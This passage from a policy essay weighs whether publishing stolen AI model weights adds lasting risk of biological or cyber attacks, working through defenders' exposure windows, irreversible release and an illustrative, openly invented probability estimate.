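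Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights*, a blog post that takes no side on whether to ban open models, makes a similar argument about terrorism. Most bioterrorists have been ineffective, and the median number of deaths in the non-state incidents on Wikipedia's list is zero. The post predicts that AI will make such attacks twice as effective before it makes them a thousand times as effective, so a first small attack would push governments to act before a catastrophic one became possible.

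This argument is reasonable for ordinary open releases, which improve in fairly small steps, but it works less well for stolen weights because theft can remove the warning time defenders would otherwise have. Suppose defenders need six months after a closed model's release to fix the flaws it can find, and open models normally catch up after five. Defenders would then be exposed for one month. If a company published a stolen copy one month after the original came out, defenders would be exposed for five months.

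Releasing a stolen model could also skip the stage of small attacks that the blog post relies on. The post acknowledges that bioterrorism is so rare, and AI progress so fast, that nobody may attempt an attack while AI is between the two levels of ability. A sudden release of a much stronger model would make this more likely. Governments could still ban further releases after the first attack, but they couldn't take back the model the attackers already had.

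### The case that one release is enough

People who worry more about open weights stress that publication is permanent. AISI calls the risk from highly capable models "persistent and irreversible". Papadatos, of the AI safety organisation SaferAI, told The Next Web that the industry "shouldn't open-source dangerous capabilities". He thinks Delangue overstates the benefits to defenders, because ransomware gangs can change tactics in a week, faster than hospitals can.

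This position is strongest where there is a threshold, such as a model good enough to guide a beginner through most of the work on a biological weapon. Once one model above that threshold is online, people can keep using it, even if every later model stays private and no matter how many other releases were harmless.

But permanence adds little if another developer would soon have published an equally dangerous model anyway. The main disagreement is therefore about what would have happened without the theft. If open developers would have crossed the threshold five months later, the stolen model adds five months of danger. If their own policies or their governments would have stopped them, it could add danger for many years. (DeepSeek's red lines and China's controls might stop some releases, but neither has faced a serious test.)

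Suppose a release raises the chance of a mass-casualty biological attack by 0.2 percentage points a year. The figure is invented, since nobody has a reliable estimate. Over five months, the release would add about 0.08 percentage points, or one chance in 1,200. Over ten years, if defences didn't improve, it would add about 2 percentage points, or one chance in 50. Even the five-month increase would mean about 800 expected deaths if such an attack would kill a million people.

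For hacking, the evidence mostly suggests that the added risk is temporary, because open models are improving quickly, attackers already have other ways to use AI, and defenders can fix many of the software flaws. A few months of earlier access could still let attackers do a lot of damage, particularly if the stolen model was much better than anything defenders had been able to use. For biology, there is a stronger case that one release would be enough to create a lasting risk, because defenders can't fix people's vulnerability to disease with a software update, and new vaccines and treatments take time to reach everyone.
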